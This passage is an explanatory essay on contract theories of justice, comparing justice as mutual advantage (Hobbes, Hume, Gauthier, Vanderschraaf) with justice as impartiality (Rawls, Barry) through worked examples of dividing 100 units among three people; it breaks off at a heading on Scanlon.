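# Justice as mutual advantage and justice as impartiality

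## The two answers to why anyone should accept rules of justice

Social contract theories in moral and political philosophy trace the authority of rules to an agreement among the people who live under them. Thomas Hobbes, John Locke, Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Immanuel Kant wrote the classic versions in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and the American philosopher John Rawls revived the tradition in 1971 with *A Theory of Justice*. Any moral theory has to explain what the rules demand and why people should follow them, and much of the appeal of social contract theory is that it answers both questions with one idea. According to *The Social Contract Tradition by Will Kymlicka (Part 1)* (2009), a summary of an essay by the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, the rules are those that people freely and reasonably agree on, and people should follow them because of that agreement.

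Contract theorists disagree about why people would agree to rules of justice. Hobbes, and in recent decades David Gauthier, held that each person accepts the rules because they serve ends the person already has. The British political theorist Brian Barry called this *justice as mutual advantage*. On this view, just rules are those each party has reason to accept because general compliance serves its own ends better than having no rules. Barry himself, like Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, held that just rules are those that can be justified to everyone, strong or weak, from a standpoint that gives no weight to bargaining power, and that each person accepts them for that reason. He called this *justice as impartiality*.

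The debate is far older than these names. *Someone Else's Shoes*, a review of Barry's work in the London Review of Books, finds the argument from advantage in Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon presents it as the position Socrates must refute. Glaucon argues that it is best to commit injustice without being punished and worst to suffer it without being able to take revenge. People who can't do the first or avoid the second agree neither to commit injustice nor to suffer it. Anyone strong enough to wrong others safely therefore has no reason to join the agreement. The opposing view is that justice is worth having for its own sake and does not depend on who holds power.

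### A contract in four parts

Few contract theorists now claim that people actually agreed to a social contract. David Hume objected in the eighteenth century that people are not bound by their ancestors' consent, and Ronald Dworkin objected in 1975 that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* reports the usual reply, which is that the contract is a thought experiment for working out what reason requires of people who could gain by agreeing. Any obligation comes from those reasons, not from the imagined agreement.

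Such a thought experiment has four parts: a no-agreement baseline, a description of the parties, a procedure for agreeing and a reason to comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* divides it into five, but these four are enough to show where the two answers differ.

The *no-agreement baseline* is what each party would have if the parties agreed on no rules, and theorists measure gains from it. The worse the baseline, the worse the terms that count as an improvement on it. Hobbes described life without agreement as "solitary, poore, nasty, brutish, and short", a baseline so bad that his parties have reason to hand over to a sovereign their right to defend themselves and to judge their own disputes. An argument from consent can therefore end up endorsing absolute rule. If the baseline is unequal and nothing restrains the bargaining, the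 parties who have least to fear from its collapse get the better terms, a result that Rawls described as "to each according to his threat advantage".

The two approaches also differ in *the parties and their motives*. Gauthier's parties have what he calls "non-tuistic" preferences, meaning that they take no interest in one another's interests. This assumption need not imply that people are selfish. One reason for it is that building goodwill into the parties would assume part of the morality that the contract was supposed to yield. Another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Dimock, is that it protects the parties, since one who brings her fellow feeling to the bargaining table invites the others to exploit it. Hubin worries instead that real people do care about others and so may have no reason to keep a bargain that only unconcerned people would have struck. Contract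 theorists who treat justice as impartiality either give the parties a different character or keep the same character and change the circumstances.

The *procedure* is how these parties reach agreement. Nearly every version forbids force and fraud and requires everyone's assent. The ban on force has prudential as well as moral grounds, because a person who signs at knifepoint is no safer than she was with no rules and will break the deal when she can. The procedures otherwise differ widely. Gauthier has well-informed parties bargain over the size of their concessions, Rawls has them choose from an "original position" in which they do not know who they are, and Scanlon looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

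Last, the parties need a *reason to comply*. An agreement can be good for everyone even though each party would do better still by breaking it while the others keep it. Economists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma. In contract theory it raises the compliance problem, the question of why parties should keep a beneficial agreement when they would gain more by breaking it. A duty to keep promises can't be assumed as the answer, because that duty is one of the things a contract theory of morality is meant to explain.

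### Two kinds of reason

The four parts can look much alike in a mutual-advantage theory and an impartial one. The theories differ more deeply in the kind of reason for accepting rules of justice that each relies on.

An *instrumental* reason depends on an end the agent already has. Someone who wants to catch the eight o'clock train has a reason to leave the house by half past seven, but she loses that reason if she decides to stay at home. Instrumental rationality is skill in choosing effective means to one's existing ends, and it provides no standard for judging those ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this conception to contractarians generally, for whom acting rationally means satisfying one's own preferences as far as possible.

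A *non-instrumental* reason does not depend on the agent's ends in this way. Suppose a man finds a wallet on an empty road, containing cash and the owner's address. No one saw him, he expects no reward, and he would feel no guilt if he kept it. If he still has a reason to return it, because the money belongs to somebody else, that reason is non-instrumental. Philosophers disagree about whether any such reasons exist, and much of the dispute over justice depends on the answer.

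This distinction is separate from the one between selfish and kind motives. A father who wants his daughter to be happy has an instrumental reason to drive her to her friend's house, since her happiness is among his ends. "Advantage" in mutual advantage can therefore be understood broadly. Cross (2001), in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, notes that Barry's label covers everything from merely avoiding violent death to more fully achieving whatever a person thinks makes life good. A mutual-advantage theorist can count charity among a charitable person's ends, but cannot tell an uncharitable person that he has a reason to share that end.

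The same point applies to justice as impartiality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, every contract theorist grants that people wish to justify themselves to others. For the Hobbesian this wish is strategic, a way of getting others to do what serves one's interests, while for Scanlon's followers it is an intrinsic desire and part of being a moral agent. But even if the desire is intrinsic, it gives an instrumental reason to look for rules that others can accept only to people who have it. To give other people a reason, the impartial theorist needs a premise that doesn't depend on the desire, usually that persons have equal moral standing.

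### How Barry and Kymlicka drew the line

Barry set out the contrast in two volumes, including *Theories of Justice* (1989), which examines two kinds of answer to the question of what social justice is. Albert Weale's *Brian Michael Barry* (2010) defines mutual-advantage rules as those people would agree on because the rules promote everyone's interests compared with having no agreement. Hume's defence of property is an example: everyone does better if secure possession confers title, so everyone has reason to respect property. Weale defines impartial rules as those people would agree on if they could not use bargaining power to get better terms.

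Power therefore plays opposite roles in the two theories, and Barry thought this was because they rely on different motives. *Justice as a Kind of Impartiality* (Nielsen, 1994) quotes a passage in which he points out that if self-interest holds an agreement together, its terms have to reflect the parties' relative strength, because otherwise the strong will have an incentive to upset it. A theorist who wants terms that ignore strength must find some other motive for keeping them. Barry found it in the desire to be able to defend one's conduct to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject.

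In the second volume, *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), Barry added a third competitor, justice as reciprocity, whose adherents are moved by fairness toward those who cooperate with them as well as by gain (*Rational, Fair, and Reasonable*, 2009). He also stated more openly the foundation of his own position, which Cross identifies as the fundamental moral equality of human beings. Cross reports that Barry accepted a critic's description of the book as an attempt to show what follows for people who already accept that equality. Barry thus conceded that he did not claim to argue anyone into impartiality from self-interest alone.

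Kymlicka drew the same division by asking which kind of equality the contract rests on. *The Social Contract Tradition by Will Kymlicka (Part 2)* (2009) summarises the relevant part of his 1991 essay "The social contract tradition". Hobbesians start from what they take to be a fact, that people are roughly equal in their capacity to harm and be harmed. Nobody is so strong that others pose no danger, so everyone has something to gain from mutual restraint. Kantians start from the moral claim that each human being has a worth that makes it wrong to treat them merely as a means. They use the contract to work out what equal worth requires, so the situation in which people make it has to respect that worth from the outset.

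Natural equality of power can fail to hold, and the same summary lists the obvious exceptions: the very young, the old, the sick and the disabled. Technology can shift the balance in either direction, by giving a weak person new abilities or by widening the gap between people with the equipment and people without it. Equality of moral standing does not depend on any of these differences. Where people are well matched in strength, a bargain between them and an impartial rule may well have much the same result, but the two theories diverge as power becomes unequal.

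In *Contemporary Political Philosophy* (1990), Kymlicka presents the major schools of modern political thought, from utilitarianism to feminism, as interpretations of what it means to treat people as equals. A Hobbesian theory fits this scheme poorly, because its parties need not regard one another as equals, only as dangerous or useful. In an article of the same year, quoted by Nielsen, Kymlicka concluded that mutual advantage is "an alternative to justice, not an alternative account of justice". Barry allowed in 1995 that it is a kind of justice, because it constrains what people may do, although Cross thinks calling it justice is only a courtesy. The summary of Kymlicka's essay contains a fair objection on the other side, that Hobbesians know their view offends common intuitions and still end up with rules that people can keep or break. Whether those rules should be called justice is partly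 a verbal matter, but what they would provide for people without power is a substantive question.

### Contractarianism and contractualism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *contractarianism* now typically refers to the Hobbesian branch of contract theory, in which self-interested or mutually unconcerned parties bargain, and *contractualism* to the Kantian branch, in which the parties seek principles they can justify to each person. In this usage, contractarianism corresponds to what Barry calls justice as mutual advantage, and contractualism to justice as impartiality.

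Authors do not keep to this usage, and the two words are easy to confuse. Nielsen calls both camps contractarian and distinguishes Gauthier's "bargaining-theory" variety from the moral variety of Rawls and Barry. The 2009 summary of Kymlicka calls both camps contractualist, one Hobbesian and the other Kantian. Kymlicka's own anthology, *Justice in Political Philosophy* (Edward Elgar), puts work by Gauthier and Gilbert Harman under the heading "Mutual Advantage Contractarianism". "Contractualism" can also mean Scanlon's theory alone, which excludes even Rawls. The safest way to place an unfamiliar author is to ignore the label and look at what motivates the parties and whether their strength affects the result.

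### Three people and a hundred units

To illustrate the difference, suppose that A, working alone, produces 40 units of goods, B produces 20 and D produces nothing. If A and B work together, they produce 100. D adds nothing to that total and needs 20 units to live. Suppose also that nobody robs anybody in the absence of rules, so the no-agreement baselines are 40, 20 and 0. The cooperative surplus is the amount the parties produce together beyond the sum of their baselines, which here is 100 − 60 = 40.

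Here are three ways of dividing the 100 units, with each person's gain or loss against the baseline in brackets.

| Division | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the producers | 60 (+20) | 40 (+20) | 0 (0) |
| D's needs met | 50 (+10) | 30 (+10) | 20 (+20) |
| Equal thirds | 33⅓ (−6⅔) | 33⅓ (+13⅓) | 33⅓ (+33⅓) |

If the producers, A and B, take everything, they split the surplus evenly and D dies. If each gives up 10 units, D has exactly enough to live on, and both producers are still better off than they would be working alone. An equal three-way split, however, leaves A with less than the 40 units A could have had without an agreement.

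A requirement that everyone gain over no agreement does not shut D out, even though D contributes nothing. The producers gain from any division that gives A more than 40 units and B more than 20, so D could receive up to nearly 40, about twice what D needs. If "everyone" includes D, the requirement even counts against giving the producers everything, because D would gain nothing.

To exclude D, a theorist has to add a further condition, such as the contribution requirement, the rule that only those who contribute to the cooperative surplus may claim a share of it. Another option is a stricter test of gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that on the contractarian picture each party has to benefit from the inclusion of all the others, so each must be able to contribute to the common product or at least threaten to disrupt it. That test compares (50, 30, 20) with a pact that A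 and B make without D, rather than with working alone, and A and B each get 10 units less when D is included.

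## The case for justice as mutual advantage

Justice as mutual advantage can permit leaving D to die, so it needs strong arguments in its favour, and its defenders have several. They hold that it assumes little about what motivates people, offers an answer to anyone who asks why she should be just at all, and explains many of the rules societies actually have. Hobbes, Hume and Gauthier each developed a version, and Peter Vanderschraaf, a philosopher at the University of California, Merced, has more recently stated conditions that any version must meet.

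### Starting from motives that nobody doubts

Moral rules require people to restrain themselves whether or not restraint gets them anything they want. Gauthier asked in 1991 what reason anybody has to accept such constraints, and why people should not drop morality as a leftover from beliefs they no longer hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded this as a "foundational crisis". Appealing to fairness or the equal worth of persons will not help someone who takes his question seriously, because she doubts those too. The mutual-advantage theorist therefore keeps moral judgements out of the parties' reasoning. If people with ordinary non-moral aims would accept the rules, the doubter has a reason to accept them that she already recognises.

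Moore, in *Gauthier's contractarian morality*, explains the appeal of justice as mutual advantage by the motive it gives people to follow moral rules. It is easy to understand why people pursue their own interests, so if moral rules further those interests, it is also easy to understand why people would follow them. Rawls also draws on the theory of rational choice, but Gauthier's project was more ambitious. In his 1983 Tanner lecture, *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier observed that Rawls uses principles of rational choice to build a theory of justice, whereas he himself was developing moral theory as part of the theory of rational choice.

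Vanderschraaf thought it a great advantage of justice as mutual advantage that it needs only "weak and therefore widely appealing assumptions" about people's beliefs and motives, meaning assumptions that are easy to satisfy (quoted in Van Schoelandt 2022, *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*). He does not suppose that people are egoists, and his theory has room for altruists and for people who care about their community. Michael Moehler even allows for envy and hatred. But Gauthier, like Rawls, thought that envy, spite and vengefulness are irrational because they make cooperation for mutual advantage impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that ruling out these feelings narrows the theory considerably, since they are common.

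Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan compared social life to Gresham's law, the observation that bad money drives good money out of circulation. They thought that even a few self-seekers can lead everyone else to behave the same way. A society that wants stable rules therefore has reason to choose rules that its least public-spirited members will find worth keeping, however few they are. This is perhaps the best argument for justice as mutual advantage, because it doesn't depend on a low opinion of human nature. But it supports a condition that just rules must meet more than an account of what makes them just. An impartial theorist could agree that self-seekers must find the rules worth keeping and still hold that something else makes those rules just.

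Even a successful argument from advantage would answer only one kind of sceptic. Anita Superson points out that Gauthier addresses the person who asks why she should be moral. He has no reply to someone who is willing to act morally but sees no need for a moral motive, or to someone who denies that there are any moral truths. He also did not try to satisfy readers whose moral intuitions conflicted with his conclusions. Van Schoelandt reports that Gauthier asked what weight such an objection could have if morality is to fit within the domain of rational choice. This reply is at least consistent, because Gauthier had promised the sceptic to use no moral premises and so could not let moral intuitions pick the rules.

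### Hobbes: fear and the gains of peace

Hobbes's parties need two motives, both common in real people. Jan Narveson, a contemporary philosopher in the Hobbesian tradition, describes them as our vulnerability to what others may do to us and the benefit we can all get from cooperating.

The example of A and B assumed that nobody robs anybody in the absence of rules. Dropping that assumption shows how the two motives add up. Suppose that A and B raid each other's stores and spend half their time on guard, so that A ends up with 10 units and B with 5. If they merely stop fighting, they get the 40 and 20 units that they can produce alone. If they also work together and split the surplus evenly, they get 60 and 40. Peace is worth 30 units to A and 15 to B, and cooperation is worth another 20 to each.

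Jean Hampton, who wrote a study of Hobbes's contract theory, found two explanations in his work for why people fight when both sides lose by it. The first is that passions such as greed and fear drive them into conflict. The second is that reason alone is enough to do so, because people in a prisoner's dilemma can't rely on one another to keep any agreement. Hobbes's remedy in *Leviathan* (1651) is a sovereign to whom everyone hands over the right of self-defence, and who punishes anyone who breaks the agreement. The threat of punishment changes what people can expect of one another. A can stop guarding her store once she knows that B has more to fear from the sovereign than to gain from a raid.

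Hobbes's argument assumes only that people want to stay alive and live in some comfort, and that they can see what would happen without rules. It gives them a reason to prefer some rules to none, but hardly any reason to prefer one set of rules to another. If the sovereign kept 80 of the 100 units and left A with 12 and B with 8, both would still do better than they did at war, so the argument supports that division too.

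According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists who treat fear as the main motive, as Narveson does, tend to arrive at a libertarian state that protects people from one another and does little else. Those who emphasize the gains of cooperation leave more room for a government that supports its citizens.

### Hume: agreement without a promise

Hume wanted to explain how rules of justice could exist before any sovereign enforced them and before anyone thought of them as moral. The three rules in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) are that people keep what they possess, that property changes hands only by consent, and that people keep their promises. He compared the way such rules arise to the way two men rowing a boat come to row in time without promising each other anything.

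The economist Robert Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, restates the idea with tools from David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Take some pattern of behaviour R in a population whose members deal with one another again and again. R is a Humean convention if it meets four conditions:

- **C1.** The whole population follows R.
- **C2.** Each member expects all the others to follow it.
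- **C3.** Each member would rather follow R than not, as long as the others do.
- **C4.** Everyone prefers the state in which all conform to R to the state in which no rule governs their dealings.

The four conditions must also be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone has reason to believe they hold, reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe it, and so on. C2 and C3 together make R a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only her own behaviour.

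C4 brings in mutual advantage. A pattern can satisfy C1 to C3 and still harm everyone who follows it. In a valley where every family avenges every insult, each family has reason to continue while the others do, because a family known to be forgiving would become an easy target. The custom is stable, but it fails C4 because all the families would be better off if it had never existed. Hume thought that the rule of property satisfies C4, because without justice society would dissolve and every person would be worse off.

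No one has to design the rule. Hume wrote that it "arises gradually", as people repeatedly find out how inconvenient it is to break it. He did not describe the process in detail, but Sugden suggests that it might begin with tacit agreements among small groups of self-interested people who find that they benefit from respecting one another's possessions, and spread from there.

Hume did not think that interest alone could fully explain justice. In a small group, each member can see that a theft threatens a practice she depends on, but in a large nation that threat is remote and the temptation to steal is immediate. Hume therefore added a second stage to his account, in which bystanders who see someone treated unjustly share her distress by sympathy and disapprove of the wrongdoer. On his theory of morals, this disapproval makes conformity to the rules an obligation. He also thought that large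 societies need governments to enforce the rules.

Lewis and Sugden explain the second stage by replacing C4 with C5, the condition that each person who conforms prefers that every other individual conform too. In Britain, for example, every driver who keeps to the left wants every other driver to do the same. C4 helps to explain why people would adopt a rule, because it compares having the rule with having none. C5 instead compares full conformity with a single breach, which helps to explain why people resent those who break a rule already in force. Sugden argues that this resentment, together with the sympathy of bystanders who follow the rule themselves, leads people to see conformity as a moral obligation.

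The claim that mutual advantage explains existing rules is strongest for the systems behind social inequities. Vanderschraaf argued in 2011, in another passage that Van Schoelandt quotes, that mutual advantage is particularly good at explaining the "complexity, diversity, and inflexibility" of these systems. The structure of conventions makes this plausible. Several rules can usually satisfy the conditions in the same situation, so different societies are likely to settle on different ones. An established rule is also likely to last, even if many people would prefer another, because nobody can gain by abandoning it alone.

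The theory explains unequal rules well, but that does not show that they are just. In the example, if nobody robbed anybody in the absence of rules, custom could settle on 79 units for A and 21 for B. Both would still gain, so C4 would give B no ground for complaint. Sugden accepts this limit, since he reads Hume as a psychologist who wants to explain why people feel bound by justice. Someone who wants to know which division is just needs a further argument.

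### Gauthier: a bargain over the surplus

Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) presents a case for justice as mutual advantage. Economists and other social scientists usually identify rationality with maximising one's own utility, a measure of how far an outcome satisfies one's preferences. Gauthier pointed out that when everyone does this directly, they often all end up worse off than necessary, as in the prisoner's dilemma. He argued that rational people would therefore agree to restrain themselves, and that morality consists of the restraints they would agree on. He thought they would also keep such an agreement with others disposed to keep it, a disposition he called constrained maximization.

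What would they agree on? The parties are well informed and take no interest in one another's interests, so each wants as much of the surplus as she can get. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions, in *Morals by Agreement (Part 3)* (2010), breaks Gauthier's method into steps. One lists the feasible outcomes, finds what each party would have without an agreement, and then finds the most that each could claim. Since the claims add up to more than there is to share, everyone has to give something up. Gauthier measured what each party gives up as a fraction of what she could have gained:

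relative concession = (highest claim − share received) ÷ (highest claim − no-agreement baseline)

His principle of *minimax relative concession* selects the outcome at which the largest of these fractions is as small as possible.

In the example, A's baseline is 40 units and B's is 20. A could claim at most 80, because B would refuse to cooperate for less than the 20 that B can produce alone. For the same reason, B could claim at most 60. Either could therefore gain up to 40 units over their baseline.

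| Shares of A and B | A's relative concession | B's relative concession | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 30 | 10/40 = ¼ | 30/40 = ¾ | ¾ |
| 60 and 40 | 20/40 = ½ | 20/40 = ½ | ½ |
| 50 and 50 | 30/40 = ¾ | 10/40 = ¼ | ¾ |

The principle selects 60 and 40, where each party concedes half of their possible gain. Moving in either direction would raise one party's concession above half. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each bargainer compares her concession with the others' and will accept terms on which hers seems reasonable relative to theirs, because otherwise she would get no share of the surplus.

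Here the principle splits the surplus equally, but it does not always do so. Suppose that B can store only 40 units and that anything more would rot. B's highest claim falls to 40 and B's largest possible gain to 20, while A's claim stays at 80. The principle now gives A 66⅔ and B 33⅓, so that each concedes a third of what she could have gained. A gains 26⅔ units and B only 13⅓, even though B could have stored more. Because the principle equalizes the proportion each person concedes, the person who can gain less from the agreement receives less of the surplus.

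D gets nothing from the bargain, because Gauthier lets people claim only from a surplus they help to produce, and the surplus is 40 units with or without D. D's highest claim is therefore zero, the same as D's baseline, and D has no possible gain to concede. The limit on claims, rather than the concession rule itself, excludes D. If D could claim the whole surplus, as A and B each can, the concession rule would give each of them a third of it, leaving A with 53⅓ units, B with 33⅓ and D with 13⅓. D would still fall short of the 20 units needed to live.

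The outcome also depends heavily on where the bargaining starts. Say that, without rules, A could rob B of 15 units, so that A would have 55 and B 5. They would still split the surplus of 40 evenly, leaving A with 75 and B with 25, so A would continue to benefit from the robbery after it had stopped. Gauthier blocked this with a version of what he called the *Lockean proviso*, which forbids bettering one's own position by worsening someone else's. Under the proviso, A may not count the stolen 15 units in the baseline, and the bargain returns to 60 and 40. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, describes the resulting starting point as a noncoercive state of nature.

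The proviso looks like a moral rule, and Gauthier had promised to use none. He argued that people won't reliably keep a bargain that rests on coercion, so parties who want the agreement to last have reason to start from a position that nobody reached by force. That may be true when the victim can make trouble later, but it is much less convincing otherwise. John Thrasher raised a similar doubt in 2014 about the assumption that the parties are symmetrically placed, arguing that it is a substantive constraint to which contractarians are not entitled. Johanna Thoma defended the assumption the following year.

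Even if the construction works, it covers less than the word "justice" suggests. In *Bargaining for Justice*, Russell Hardin calls it a partial theory because it applies only to the gains from joint effort, and he thinks that whether it is compelling depends essentially on minimax relative concession. The principle governs 40 of the 100 units that A and B produce. It does not address the other 60, or why A can produce twice as much alone as B can.

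### Gauthier's revision of 2013

Gauthier later gave up the idea that the parties are bargainers. In his 1986 theory, they were maximisers who accepted constraints because doing so benefited them. In his late essays, discussed in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Rational Deliberation*, he called the orthodox maximising theory of rational choice "mistaken" and wanted to replace it with one based on Pareto-optimality and cooperation. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no one can get more without someone else getting less. In his 2013 account, the parties are "rational cooperators" who look for such outcomes so that no benefit of cooperation goes unused.

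Under the new principle, *maximin proportionate gain*, each party has a cooperative minimum, which is what she gets if none of the benefits of cooperation go to her, and a cooperative maximum, which is what she gets if all of them do. Her proportionate gain is her gain over the minimum divided by the difference between the maximum and the minimum. The parties choose the outcome that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. A's minimum is 40 and A's maximum is 80, so a share of 60 is a gain of 20 out of a possible 40, or one half. B's share of 40 also gives a proportionate gain of one half.

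A party who concedes a quarter of her possible gain keeps three quarters of it, so minimising the largest proportional concession and maximising the smallest proportional gain always pick the same division. Moehler (2016), in *Orthodox rational choice contractarianism*, therefore treats the new principle as the old one renamed, and agrees with Gauthier that the orthodox approach cannot justify the principle.

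The argument for the principle changes, and so does the answer to the person who asks why she should be just. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Gauthier kept self-interest as his cooperators' only motive. He changed their conception of rational action. But the theory originally appealed because it relied on a conception the doubter already accepted. A doubter who thinks being rational means getting as much as possible of what she wants can now ask why she should pass up a larger gain for herself because the outcome would not be Pareto-optimal. Gauthier now needs to give her an argument about rationality instead of one about morality, and it isn't obvious that the new argument is easier to make.

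Pareto-optimality also leaves most of the choice open. Giving A 79 units and B 21 is Pareto-optimal, and so is giving A 60 and B 40, or A 50, B 30 and D 20. In each case, nobody can have more unless somebody else has less. To choose a single division, the cooperators have to care about the smallest proportionate gain, and avoiding waste does not by itself give them a reason to.

### Vanderschraaf's four conditions

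Vanderschraaf, in *Strategic Justice* (2019), follows Hume instead. He defines conventions as equilibrium solutions to the games that represent social life, and he claims that justice consists of conventions for situations in which people's interests partly coincide and partly conflict. In one of his cases, two musicians both need quiet to practise and have to agree on who plays when. In another, hunters can catch a deer if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to run after a passing hare. Vanderschraaf calls such conventions arbitrary only in the sense that more than one would work, since the people involved do care which one they end up with.

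Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable*, lists the four conditions that he considers necessary for a system of justice as mutual advantage:

- **Conflicting interests.** The members' interests partly conflict, so each of them has something to hold back from.
- **Gain for contributors.** If all of them hold back, each does better than if none did.
- **Negative mutual expectations.** Each expects that if she breaks the rules, the others will stop restraining themselves towards her and she will end up worse off.
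- **Positive mutual expectations.** Each expects that if she keeps the rules, the others will restrain themselves towards her as the rules require.

Vanderschraaf uses the two expectations to answer "why be just?". A member has good reason to obey the rules because, given what the others will do, obedience serves her own ends. The expectations resemble Sugden's C2 and C3 but also specify what happens to someone who breaks the rules. Vanderschraaf measures gains from a harsher baseline than Gauthier's, a free-for-all in which everyone tries to take advantage of everyone else, without even the restraint of prudence.

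Several readers have doubts about this baseline and its role in the theory. Sugden finds its definition complicated and its rationale not fully explained. Weithman (2021), in *Justice & its motives*, traces Vanderschraaf's account of justice and his reason for being just to two conditions, negative mutual expectations and "baseline consistency". He questions the second, which ties just conventions to what people would have without any conventions. According to Virginia Tech's summary, *Michael Moehler publishes on strategic justice and conventions* (2021), Moehler argues in an article that baseline consistency may clash with other features of a convention-based theory and so limit the societies to which Vanderschraaf's theory applies. Near the end of the book, Vanderschraaf also adds a condition to remove equilibria that are not "genuinely just". Sugden remarks that Vanderschraaf says little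 about why this condition belongs to justice if justice is mutual advantage.

The four conditions do not include the contribution requirement, which most writers on mutual advantage had taken for granted. The requirement seems to follow from negative mutual expectations, because if people who break the rules lose the benefits, then only those who do their part receive them. Vanderschraaf replies that this would follow only if every member of society either kept the rules or broke them. Some people can do neither, because they have interests but cannot pursue them by their own efforts, and so have no such efforts to restrain and no contribution to withhold.

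Negative mutual expectations apply to a thief who raids B's store, because she breaks the rules, while positive ones apply to A and B, who keep the rules and can expect benefits in return. Neither condition applies to D, so Vanderschraaf's list does not entitle D to 20 units, but it does not forbid A and B to provide them either. A theorist who wants to exclude D has to defend the contribution requirement separately. Vanderschraaf had already used this point in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011) against the vulnerability objection, which holds that justice as mutual advantage is an inadequate account of justice because people like D are owed nothing under it. He argued that this objection presupposes the contribution requirement.

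It is easier to show that the conditions permit a share for D than to show that self-interested producers would keep providing it. Vanderschraaf tries to show the latter with a model he calls the Provider-Recipient Game. Eriksson objects to his dropping the contribution requirement to permit D's share. She thinks a theory without that requirement can no longer claim to be a theory of mutual advantage.

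## The case for justice as impartiality

Justice as impartiality starts from the thought that one person's ability to manage without another is no reason for the other to go without. Its defenders therefore need an agreement in which no one can use that ability to get better terms. Rawls, Scanlon and Barry all rely on a moral premise to keep bargaining power out. Rawls builds the premise into the limits on what the parties know, by hiding from them who they are. Scanlon lets them know who they are and builds it into their motive instead. Barry applies Scanlon's method to social institutions.

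### Rawls: choosing without knowing who you are

Rawls's early version of the theory, in *Justice as Fairness* (1958), did not use the veil of ignorance. He imagined self-interested people who already live under shared practices and meet from time to time to hear complaints about them. Before hearing any complaint, they must agree on principles for judging complaints, and those principles will also bind them later. Anyone who proposes a principle to suit her present position may later find others using it against her. Rawls compared their situation to that of someone designing a practice "in which his enemy were to assign him his place". He thought such people would start from equality and then allow inequalities that benefit everyone, for example by encouraging more effort.

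Binding people in advance does not remove all bargaining power. If A is confident that she will always produce more than B, she can propose that everyone keep what they make, expecting the rule to benefit her for life. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls addressed this problem by placing the parties behind a *veil of ignorance*. They choose principles for the basic institutions of their society without knowing their own characteristics or their social and historical circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the veil's purpose as impartiality of judgment. Each party wants as large a share as possible of what Rawls called primary goods: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. But she doesn't know which share will be hers, so she has to consider every position as one she might occupy.

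Rawls argued that people in this situation would follow the *maximin* rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Of the three divisions of 100 units described earlier, the one that gives everything to the producers has a smallest share of 0, the one that meets D's needs has 20, and equal thirds has 33⅓. A party who might turn out to be D therefore chooses equal thirds. If the veil hid only which of the two producers she was, she would choose 50 units for each producer and nothing for D. Rawls assumed that citizens cooperate fully over a complete life, so his own veil may not cover D's position.

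The result also depends on the total being fixed. Suppose instead that A and B work less when extra effort doesn't earn them more, and that the parties can choose among three arrangements.

| Arrangement | A | B | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Moderate rewards | 44 | 30 | 26 | 100 |
| Producers keep everything | 66 | 44 | 0 | 110 |

Maximin now selects moderate rewards, because D gets 26 units instead of 24. Rawls's *difference principle* also selects them, since it permits inequalities only if they benefit the people who have least. All three people also do better under moderate rewards than with no agreement, although Rawls's parties don't need to check this.

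Many critics have doubted that a rational person would follow maximin. In Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, Anthony de Jasay, a defender of property and freedom of contract, points to the psychology it requires, including Rawls's assumption that the chooser "cares very little, if anything, for what he might gain above the minimum stipend". The economist John Harsanyi thought the parties should instead reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. A party who did so and simply counted units would let the producers keep everything, because that gives the highest average share, 36⅔ units. She would hesitate only if she gave extra weight to the starvation of a person with 0 units.

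The philosopher Lara Buchak takes a position between the two. Her chooser starts with the worst share and adds each step up from it, multiplied by a weight. If the chooser dislikes risk, the weight is smaller than the probability of doing at least that well. In one of Buchak's examples, it is the square of that probability. The chooser has two chances in three of doing at least as well as the person in the middle and one chance in three of coming top, so moderate rewards are worth 26 + (4/9 × 4) + (1/9 × 14) = 29⅓ to her. Equal shares are worth 24, and letting the producers keep everything is worth 22. She therefore chooses moderate rewards, as a follower of maximin would, but she would accept a slightly smaller share for D if A and B gained enough.

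This dispute hardly matters when the total is fixed. The average share is 33⅓ however the parties divide 100 units, so anyone who dislikes risk at all in Buchak's sense will choose equal thirds. The parties need maximin only when unequal shares can increase the total.

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects to the information that Buchak gives her parties. To assign the probabilities she needs, they must know how many people would belong to each social class under every principle they consider. Weithman doubts that anyone could know this for some of the principles. He also argues that the parties' task of choosing first principles for a whole society calls for moral ideals more demanding than impartiality, and that these ideals rule out giving them the information. Deciding what the parties may know is thus already a moral decision.

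Rawls builds his moral premise into the veil of ignorance. His parties need no moral motive, because the design of their situation forces each of them to take everyone's interests into account. A real producer who knows that she can make 40 units alone may ask why she should care what she would have chosen if she had not known it. Rawls answers that people's talents and starting advantages are morally arbitrary. In *Justice as Something Else*, de Jasay (1996) replies that this will not impress anyone who has yet to adopt moral rules, and that it isn't clear why a morally arbitrary fact should be left out when people decide how to share things. His first point is correct, so the veil cannot persuade someone who rejects the premise, though it can still show people who accept the premise what follows from it.

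### Scanlon: objections that others can't answer

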